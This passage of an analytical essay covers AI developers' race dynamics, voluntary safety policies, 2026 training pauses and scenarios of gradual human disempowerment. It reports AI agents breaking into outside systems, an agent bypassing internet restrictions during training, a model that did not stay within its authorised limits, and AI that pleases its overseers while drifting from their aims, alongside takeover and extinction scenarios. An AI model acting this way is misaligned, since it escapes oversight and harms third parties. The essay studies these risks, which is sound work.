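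How bad a developer considers doom to be matters as much as how likely it is. If a company counts only the loss of its own business, worth −1, and not the harm to everyone else, its threshold is 50%. At a risk of 20% it then has every reason to build, while a government that valued doom at −9 would face a stag hunt. The harm to everyone else is an ordinary external cost, and liability is one way to make the company count more of it. A company that has caused the end of the world can't pay damages, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that liability could still help, because smaller accidents and the final catastrophe would come from the same failure to control the AI. A developer that feared paying for the accidents would therefore be less likely to cause the catastrophe.

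With more developers, each has to trust all the others. If a developer has five rivals and believes each has a 90% chance of pausing, the chance that all five will pause is only 59%. At a 15% risk of doom, a developer in the two-player example already needs 63% confidence that its rival will pause. Fairly trustworthy companies could therefore race because none could rely on all the others.

Inspections could raise this confidence, but only if they can detect a secret project in time. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argue that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI, and propose alternatives such as an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, verification slows the race while developers are still some way from AGI, but makes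 the last stage, when one of them might break out, less stable.

The probability of doom may also change during an agreement. If researchers used a pause to reduce it from 20% to 5%, building alone would go from a loss of 1.00 to a gain of 0.50. The stag hunt would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma, and developers that had paused out of self-interest would hold back only if the penalty for breaking the agreement exceeded 0.50. A pause that makes AI safer can therefore become harder to maintain, so the parties would do well to agree on inspections and penalties at the start, while each still prefers to wait.

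## What AI developers did under competition, 2023 to 2026

AI developers often defend their speed by arguing that if one of them slowed down alone, a less careful company would overtake it and nobody would be safer. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, no developer would hold back on its own. Anthropic and OpenAI are test cases for this prediction because both have promised precautions and both stopped some of their own work in 2026.

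In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race and so release unsafe systems. Assuming organisations carried on as before, the experts rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5, tied for highest with dangerous AI capabilities, and put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6%. Assuming organisations took practical precautions, they put that chance at no more than 10%. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, so some experts may have had mainly financial damage in mind.

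### The pledge of 2023

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, which sorted AI models into levels by how much harm they could do (Anthropic, 2023). Each level required certain precautions against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release if its models advanced faster than it could put the precautions in place.

Anthropic planned to test its models for danger each time their effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods. The tests were meant to give a warning once a model reached one-sixth of the dangerous level. If that level were 60 units, the warning would start at 10. A model tested at 9 units would not trigger it, and under the fourfold rule the next test would come at 36, which is late but still below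 60.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which its partners would keep the models they already had. It rejected the excuse that other companies' models were just as dangerous, because accepting it could start a race to the bottom. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe.

Anthropic soon widened the exception in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, points to a footnote in the policy's second version. The footnote let Anthropic lower its precautions if another developer was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent precautions. The summary of that version still described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate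 safeguards.

The policy changed what Anthropic did even without a pause. In May 2025 the company activated stronger protections, including programs that block conversations about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had done this alone at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's, and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. Anthropic could therefore bear a moderate cost alone and still compete, and its rivals copied at least the form of its policy.

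### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In the new text, the company blames a collective-action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*.

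In a post about the change, Anthropic gave further reasons. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them was weak evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic also said that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that no single company could take some of the precautions planned for later models. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

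Williams and Freund explain that the pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered expensive measures or a pause.

Anthropic was also thinking about commercial pressure. A week before the change, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had admitted that the company struggled to balance safety with profits. But Anthropic had not paused and then fallen behind, and it acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". The withdrawal therefore shows what Anthropic expected to lose by pausing, but not what it would have lost.

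Anthropic's new policy makes delay depend on rivals. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them, much as a player in a stag hunt cooperates when the others do. But it makes no promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

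Critics disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Many people had thought the earlier pledge was binding, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One commenter replied that employees had described the policy to them as binding in more than a dozen conversations. Another objected that a company that can change a commitment at any time hasn't committed to anything. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regretted the loss of firm commitments but preferred an open change to a silent one. Williams and Freund also came round to this view, but worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

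The objection about changing commitments matters most for the race, because a rival that would hold back if Anthropic did needs to be confident that Anthropic will. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, Amodei and the board unanimously approved the new policy. If a company's leaders can cancel its pledge when competition gets harder, rivals have little reason to rely on that pledge.

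### The pauses of August

In July 2026 a letter from employees called for "Pacing the Frontier". The first pauses came after incidents in testing. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

On 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on its next model, Astra, wherever that work did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. The company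 began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after that run restarted.

On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the next day.

Each company paused without any assurance that the other would do the same. Both were soon releasing new models, so although the pauses may have set both back, they did not drive either company out of the market.

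### Amodei's proposal and the replies

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". It followed the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes the plan. Outside evaluators would work inside the leading companies, with access similar to employees'. The companies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from the United States and other democracies. Finally, these democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, including China's.

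Anthropic committed itself to the outside evaluators at once, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would follow. This was a small success for acting first, since a competitor matched the commitment without a law or treaty requiring it. But evaluators burden a company far less than a long delay would, and they can't stop a training run unless somebody gives them the power to. Critics also questioned how independent the evaluators would be. Anthropic has suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, but sceptics object to its financial and personal ties to the industry, as Olson (2026) notes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*.

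Altman supported a slower pace in general but said that progress would remain rapid. Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right", according to ANI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. This is another case of a company holding back alone. Donald Trump rejected new guardrails, and Axios reported his view that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president.

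Amodei argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, but that depends on who slows down. Suppose American developers lead by 5 points on some capability scale and everyone gains 10 points a year. If everyone slows to 6 points a year, the lead stays at 5. If only the Americans slow to 6, the others gain 4 points a year on them and catch up in 15 months.

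A slowdown that everyone obeyed would also preserve the leaders' advantage over smaller companies, which explains some of the hostility to the plan. Olson reports that the White House adviser David Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have raised this objection several times. Olson also reports that officials including Sacks call the push for regulation an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules for their own benefit. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting a few powerful companies from one country set the limits. He also opposed Amodei's request that the government exempt them from antitrust law, which may otherwise stop competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce.

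Ten days after the essay, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. The launch did not break Amodei's word, because he had asked for a coordinated slowdown and had not promised to unilaterally stop releasing models. But it shows that the essay changed little in the short run.

### A longer pause, a shelved model and an accord

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and by 25 September had announced a wider pause in training its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

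| Pause | What stopped | How long | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Release of GPT-6 Astra from 3 September |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | Release of GPT-6 Astra from 3 September |
| Anthropic, summer | External cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
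| OpenAI, September | Other training, evaluation and use with tools of its most capable models | Until it is confident in new safeguards | Work on less capable models, which the pause did not cover |

On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This is the strongest case of restraint in the record, because OpenAI gave up a planned product while its rivals continued to bring out new models. Anthropic had launched Opus 5.5 six days before the report, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after it, though with restricted access at first. OpenAI did still have a current product, GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old.

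As Google's announcement also illustrates, developers had no scheme for pausing together, and nothing obliged Google or Anthropic to stop in September 2026 because OpenAI had. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a safety evaluation pauses certain work, and the other developers pause related work once notified. They resume only after someone has analysed the danger and put precautions in place. The company that finds a problem therefore doesn't fall behind the others by admitting it.

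On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court. Auditors might make each company more confident about what the others are doing, which would help in a stag hunt, but they would not penalise a company that decided to race. On the same day Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

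### Why the companies stopped

Players in the prisoner's dilemma have only two choices, but a company can hold back a little, or for a short time, and this can be worthwhile even if its rivals carry on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each week of delay costs a developer $100 million and that another incident would cost it $2 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. If two weeks of repairs reduce the chance of an incident from 20% to 5%, they cut the company's expected losses by $300 million and cost $200 million, so it pauses.

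Another two weeks would reduce the chance of an incident from 5% to 2%. That reduction is worth only $60 million to the company, so it resumes work. But if an incident would also do $8 billion of damage to other people, the extra two weeks would be worth $300 million to everyone combined, and the company has resumed too soon. We should therefore expect short pauses after an incident from a firm that looks after its own interests and ignores part of the harm to others.

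Sincere concern about safety probably also played a part. Leading researchers were alarmed, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before it could harm the public. But OpenAI could have made the same decision out of commercial caution, because a model that exceeds its authority is also a bad product.

Fear of legal trouble would explain why the pauses followed incidents. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, was investigating the industry. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It is not clear whether the companies knew about the inquiry when they paused.

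Planned share offerings give AI developers reasons for both caution and speed. Olson reported that Anthropic might soon file to raise $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion, and an accident shortly before such a sale would be expensive. But investors also pay for growth. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, notes that AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown and sees the markets as a strong incentive to keep going. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it worked on safety. If safety was the real reason, the delay is a more costly sign of concern than an essay, but a company may also postpone a sale for other reasons.

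Sacks and Gurley's explanation, that the leaders want to keep their advantage, applies better to the proposals than to the pauses. A company that slows down can keep its lead only if its competitors slow down too. When OpenAI stopped alone, it gave its competitors a chance to catch up. The title of Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* raises the possibility of a "strategic retreat", and the article expresses doubt that commercial rivals will restrain themselves. It cites the example of Boeing, which was under pressure to catch up with Airbus and hid the limitations of its 737 Max, which ultimately led to deaths.

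Self-interest and sincerity can also go together. The investor Gavin Baker, one of Amodei's critics, told his followers that Amodei surely meant what he wrote, but that the proposals would benefit Anthropic's business in the long run. The details of a rule are better evidence than a company's support for it. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to crush them. An antitrust exemption that let the largest companies set the limits would be easier to abuse.

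Martin thinks the companies see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but he describes each as unwilling to slow down without assurance that the other will not take advantage. That is closer to a stag hunt, in which a company that trusted its rival would want to hold back. The conditional promises in Anthropic's new policy and Altman's quick agreement on evaluators also fit a stag hunt better. The evidence can't settle the matter, because nobody has yet offered either company a long pause that it could trust the other to keep.

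### Rules that bind every rival

A law can change the incentives in both games. In a prisoner's dilemma, a large enough penalty makes restraint the better choice. In a stag hunt, a law that applies to both firms can make each more confident that the other will hold back. Early supporters of voluntary policies expected that laws would be needed too. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that not every developer would adopt voluntary policies and that the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer.

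The first laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, are only a partial remedy. California's SB 53 requires them to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. According to Williams and Freund, it also requires quarterly reports on these risks. New York's RAISE Act also requires a published framework. According to WXXI News and Mondaq, developers must register from November 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

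These requirements turn part of what Anthropic volunteered in 2023 into a legal duty, so a company can't save money by publishing nothing. They also help outsiders and competitors see what each developer is doing. But a duty to publish a safety framework is much weaker than a duty to stop when the safeguards are inadequate, and a developer could publish a framework while still racing. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. We would expect this from a firm that wants to escape a race, though a market leader might want such rules too.

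American law also has little power over Chinese developers that do not depend on the American market. Chinese companies make most of the best open models, which anyone can download and run, and some American businesses use them to save money. If Washington slowed only its own developers, more customers might switch to Chinese models. Olson notes that banning or restricting those models might cause many American businesses to revolt. Amodei's plan includes strict limits on exports of AI chips, which could slow foreign developers without their consent. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggests that governments restrict the electricity and water that data centres use, but each government can do this only on its own territory.

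Amodei thinks the easiest agreement for governments to reach would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder, followed by limiting how fast AI can improve itself, and then a full pause. The easiest agreements would therefore do the least to slow the race. According to Axios, the United States announced on 25 September that it would have a channel with China for discussing AI incidents, as well as a wider dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Neither country has agreed to limit how fast its companies develop AI.

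## The scenario of an automated economy that no one steers

People might lose control slowly, as ordinary firms and governments hand one task after another to AI that mostly does what they ask. Warnings about the race between AI developers usually concern a sudden disaster caused by one powerful system, but *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how the slower process could end in human extinction. "Multipolar" means that several independent actors are involved and none of them controls the outcome.

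### The production web

Critch's story begins with software that analyses a company's cash flow, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do most of their work, and some companies replace their chief executive with it. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind, so more companies automate.

The most automated companies also negotiate fastest, and they begin to trade mainly with one another. Construction firms, property companies, utilities and suppliers of materials do business with robotic factories that can build almost anything. Together they can get everything they need without dealing with outside companies. Critch calls this network the production web. Within a few years, most of its companies have replaced all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

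People are better off at first, because the web sells them goods at very low prices. This makes it hard to take the companies to court, since competition cases depend mainly on whether consumers have been harmed. Banks run by people are too slow for the web, so its companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they would need for an audit. Each company aims, roughly, to produce as much as possible, but its exact objectives are hidden in the parameters of its software, so even its board can't tell whether it is still serving people or merely keeping them happy.

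By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the factories are too well defended to shut down. The companies no longer have to please anyone. They gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans die out.

### Why changing the cast changes little

Critch retells the story with different details, but people die out in every version. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand regular reports from the companies. But some countries relax their rules to attract the web, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. In the fastest version, automated organisations start covering the Earth with factories in the second year.

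Critch calls such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues when somebody interferes with one part of it, and agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who does which job. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up, and different people may lead at different times. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave the group.

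Critch also imagines two countries that deter each other by threatening total retaliation. If a detection system raises a false alarm, an automatic response kills everyone. Putting people in control of the weapons doesn't help if they believe the alarm and have orders to retaliate. More reliable detectors would reduce the risk, but the danger also comes from the threats themselves.

Competition keeps the production web going because if one company closes or chooses a more cautious AI, its rivals take its business. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as improve individual AI systems. His account resembles Allan Dafoe's argument that competition limits which technologies survive, but Critch applies the idea to a specific sequence of events.

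Whether a process can continue without one firm's participation depends on the market. The speed race in stock trading goes on when one firm drops out, but in a small German petrol market, a single station without pricing software seems to have been enough to keep margins down. Critch's production web requires an economy that works more like stock trading than like that petrol market.

### Why would the owners get nothing?

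Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI do what its users want, raised the best-known objection in a discussion with Critch. He argued that competition can explain why companies would automate, trade quickly and reinvest most of their earnings, but not why the proceeds never reach the shareholders. A company whose AI served its owners could be just as efficient and still give them its wealth when they asked. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories.

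Christiano concluded that the story depends on an alignment failure, meaning AI that does not want what its owners want, but he did not think such a failure unlikely. In 2019 he had warned of a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which AI made people much better at getting whatever they could measure.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, an automated chief executive at first meets regularly with the board to check its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to stop holding them. The AI warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law might not allow.

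Christiano answered that an AI which keeps its board content while drifting from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment. The two men disagreed partly about terminology and partly about how much a company would lose by continuing to serve people.

Christiano thought it would lose very little. Suppose most investors reinvest 99% of their income, while one group reinvests less and spends the rest on human needs. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, the group fares as follows by the time everyone else's wealth has grown 10,000-fold.

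| Share of income reinvested | Growth in the group's wealth | Its share of the economy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 100% |
| 95% | about 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 80% | about 1,700-fold | 17% |
| 50% | about 105-fold | 1% |

Christiano roughly estimated that a group reinvesting 95% would lose about half its share, a little more than this calculation suggests. Either way, people could keep a great deal of influence if looking after them took only a few per cent of income. If it took half, they would grow much richer but lose almost all their influence.

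Critch expected the costs to be higher early on. He imagined a subculture in one country that cared more about efficiency than about human values. The subculture would make the country richer, and rival countries would copy it to keep up. He thought companies could also agree more easily on a simple goal, such as more production, than on a complicated one, such as human wellbeing. Christiano doubted that companies would cooperate in this way, because an American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese rival would lose business to it.

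Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, doubted that governments would stand by. The United States, its allies and China produced much of the world's output, and they had regulated companies for reasons far less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest and competent, they would warn that the production web was going to kill everyone. A handful of governments could then force it to slow down. Shulman agreed that competition mattered, because it was the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned AI so much freedom.

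Critch's story therefore holds only if human control is expensive, agreements fail, and each loss of control looks acceptable when it happens. Christiano's objection holds only if AI protects its owners' long-term interests even when they are tempted to neglect them. Developers have not built AI that meets this standard, as GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates. But OpenAI shelved that model while rivals kept releasing theirs, which counts against Critch's story.

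The objection also leaves out people who own no shares. A thousand companies could each serve their shareholders faithfully and together ruin a river, much as Hardin's herdsmen ruin their pasture. This could happen without any alignment failure, but only if governments failed at ordinary environmental regulation, even once the damage threatened everyone's life.

### Institutions that stop needing people

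Most people's influence comes from their work and their votes, not from owning companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could weaken this influence even if each system did what its operator asked. People steer institutions deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions have also served people because they depended on people's labour and cooperation, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may have mattered more. It is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

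In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. If AI does the work, companies have less reason to make what people want. Automated companies that mostly bought from one another would also avoid most of the lost sales in the earlier model of layoffs.

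States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that collects £80 of every £100 in revenue from its workers loses £40 if it neglects their health and schooling until they pay half as much. If AI companies provide £90 and workers £10, the same neglect loses it £5. Human police and soldiers can refuse orders, so replacing them with automated ones would remove another check on the government.

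Kulveit and colleagues find a partial precedent in rentier states, where income such as oil revenue funds the government in place of taxes on citizens. These governments can often ignore the public and use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so something besides dependence on taxpayers can keep a government responsive. Norway still needs its people's labour, though, so its example doesn't show what would happen in a state that needed neither their taxes nor their work.

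Culture has similarly depended on people, because ideas spread through human minds. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems create ideas and pass them to one another, a harmful ideology could survive without human followers. A small early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about it online, their writing entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies could imitate it with little prompting. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that Sydney's spread did little harm.

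They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably, perhaps on a basic income, while most of the economy serves purposes they did not choose. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities because automated companies outbid them for land and energy. The group in the table that reinvests half its income could face this problem, because it becomes 105 times richer while everyone else becomes 10,000 times richer and the amount of land stays the same.

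Using one institution to correct another can create a new dependence. If a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs, it solves their immediate problem, but they then rely on the government for income while it no longer relies on them for taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this. They quote a 2024 forecast in which Critch gave a 50% chance that people would gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result. In the 2021 discussion, he had put a similar scenario at 10% or more. Both figures are personal judgements, and neither the production web nor the argument by Kulveit and colleagues provides a way to calculate them.

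### Natural selection among AI systems

A related argument concerns which AI systems would run such an economy. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection:

- Individuals differ from one another.
- New individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
- Some kinds spread faster than others.

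Natural selection can act on AI systems even though they have no genes, because the systems differ in their goals and abilities, developers base new versions on old ones, and customers buy more of some than of others. Hendrycks expects competition to favour systems with fewer ethical constraints. An AI that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught, so the second will sometimes earn more.

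If companies copy permissive systems 10% more often than others in each round of replacement, the permissive share can grow from 1% of all systems to half in about 48 rounds, or four years at one round a month. If fines and lost customers cancel out the advantage, the share stays at 1%. The result depends on what people reward and punish, as it did in the experiments with models trained to persuade.

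Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an AI spread at people's expense, whether or not the AI intends this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, gives the example of AI that helps people build systems that are more capable and harder to understand. By this definition, software that takes someone's job can count as selfish even if it obeys every instruction. Evidence of selfishness in this sense is therefore not enough to show that AI will seek power.

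Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that AI development is more like domestication than evolution in the wild. Farmers choose which animals reproduce, and often favour docile ones. Developers can predict some effects of a change, borrow ideas from competing products, and redesign a system from scratch, none of which natural selection can do. Fierce competition between products can therefore favour obedience if buyers want it.

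But buyers can choose badly. Hendrycks points out that an AI can spread because it seems useful even when it isn't, and users who liked GPT-4o's flattery helped select for that trait. Domestication also protects the buyer's interests better than other people's. A company, for example, may want an AI that obeys its managers and deceives its customers.

Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion that natural selection could make highly intelligent AI systems dangerous, but only if those systems "go feral", meaning that they reproduce and compete without human supervision. Boudry describes Friederich as much more worried about AI risk than he is in a forum post also called *The Selfish Machine*, and restated his own case in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). Their agreement despite this difference suggests that the main question is whether people will keep control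 over which systems are copied. If automated companies chose AI for other automated companies, as they might in the production web, the comparison with domestication would no longer hold.

### Would people let it happen?

People who lose their jobs may still own shares, pensions and land. Kulveit and colleagues respond with an example from Beren Millidge: England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting with most of the advantages. This shows that owners can lose influence when others grow richer faster, but not that they will end up unable to feed themselves. Ownership is little help to people who start with nothing, unless governments redistribute some of it.

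Kulveit and colleagues fear that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to write laws and explain what they meant. Voters would find it harder to understand what they were voting for, and strikes would put less pressure on the government. This is plausible, but politicians already depend on officials and lawyers whose work few voters can follow, and voters still remove governments. The danger would be greater if politicians' advisers all relied on a few AI systems with the same faults.

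Jedlička (2026) makes the most detailed recent criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He complains that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, so people seem to watch passively as they lose power. People have resisted in the past. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

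Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the early machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes also work only while employers need the strikers, so people who act before AI can replace them have more bargaining power than those who wait. Jedlička adds that people may act on mistaken beliefs about AI. A company that falsely blames AI for its layoffs could therefore provoke opposition to the technology.

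He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while China's government tightly controls its companies. These differences weaken the claim that disempowerment would be the same everywhere. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries which give up some of AI's economic benefits might fall behind those that don't. Much depends on the size of this loss, which nobody has measured.

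Jedlička imagines people whose jobs and investments depend on AI forming a political bloc to defend it against those who have lost out. The conflict could begin before AI can run an economy, because people may respond to what they expect it to do.

AI could also help people act together. Kulveit and colleagues suggest better forecasting tools and AI delegates that represent people's interests in negotiations. Honest forecasts would be especially useful if governments disagreed about the danger, because that disagreement can be enough to prevent a pause. They would help less when each step towards automation brought a clear profit and only a tiny increase in risk.

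Governments have stopped profitable practices before. In 1987 they agreed to cut production of chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, and production later fell almost everywhere. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation and nuclear power, where firms also develop risky technology under commercial pressure. Critch himself cites research that found competition can sometimes raise safety standards.

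These precedents make it hard to believe that competition always wins, but they are easier cases in some ways. Industry found substitutes for the chemicals, and a plane crash is obvious to everyone, whereas people may enjoy lower prices for years while losing control of an economy. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI as a stopgap, because the more profit a rule prevents, the more companies gain by getting round it. The tobacco industry delayed regulation for decades by lobbying governments and influencing public opinion, though many countries did eventually adopt smoking rules.

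### Which steps have happened

The early steps have some evidence behind them, but the later ones have much less.

| Step | Evidence so far | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Firms let AI work with less human checking | Human review of code declined at the company with the 2× mandate | That firms which keep their checks lose out to rivals |
| Automated firms trade mainly with one another | Programs trade with one another on stock exchanges, under rules that people set | That whole industries could do without human suppliers and customers |
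| Work stops being most people's source of income | An early study found that AI lowers the share of income that goes to labour | That new jobs and redistribution fail to make up for it |
| Governments neglect people they no longer need | Some oil-rich states are less responsive to their citizens | That income from AI would have this effect in established democracies |
| Automated firms use up what people need to live | None | The whole step, including the failure of every government to stop it |

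Differences of opinion about each step lead to very different forecasts. If someone gives each of the five steps an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole sequence has a 33% chance, compared with 3% if they give each step a 50% chance. People could also suffer a serious loss of influence without the last step, so the earlier steps are worth watching even if extinction is unlikely.

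Wages may be a poor warning sign that humans are losing control of the economy. In a simple illustrative model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as automation begins, then collapse before it is complete. The researchers suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the share of major company decisions that AI makes and the amount it spends without supervision. A rise in these figures could reveal a loss of control while most people still had jobs and the power to object.
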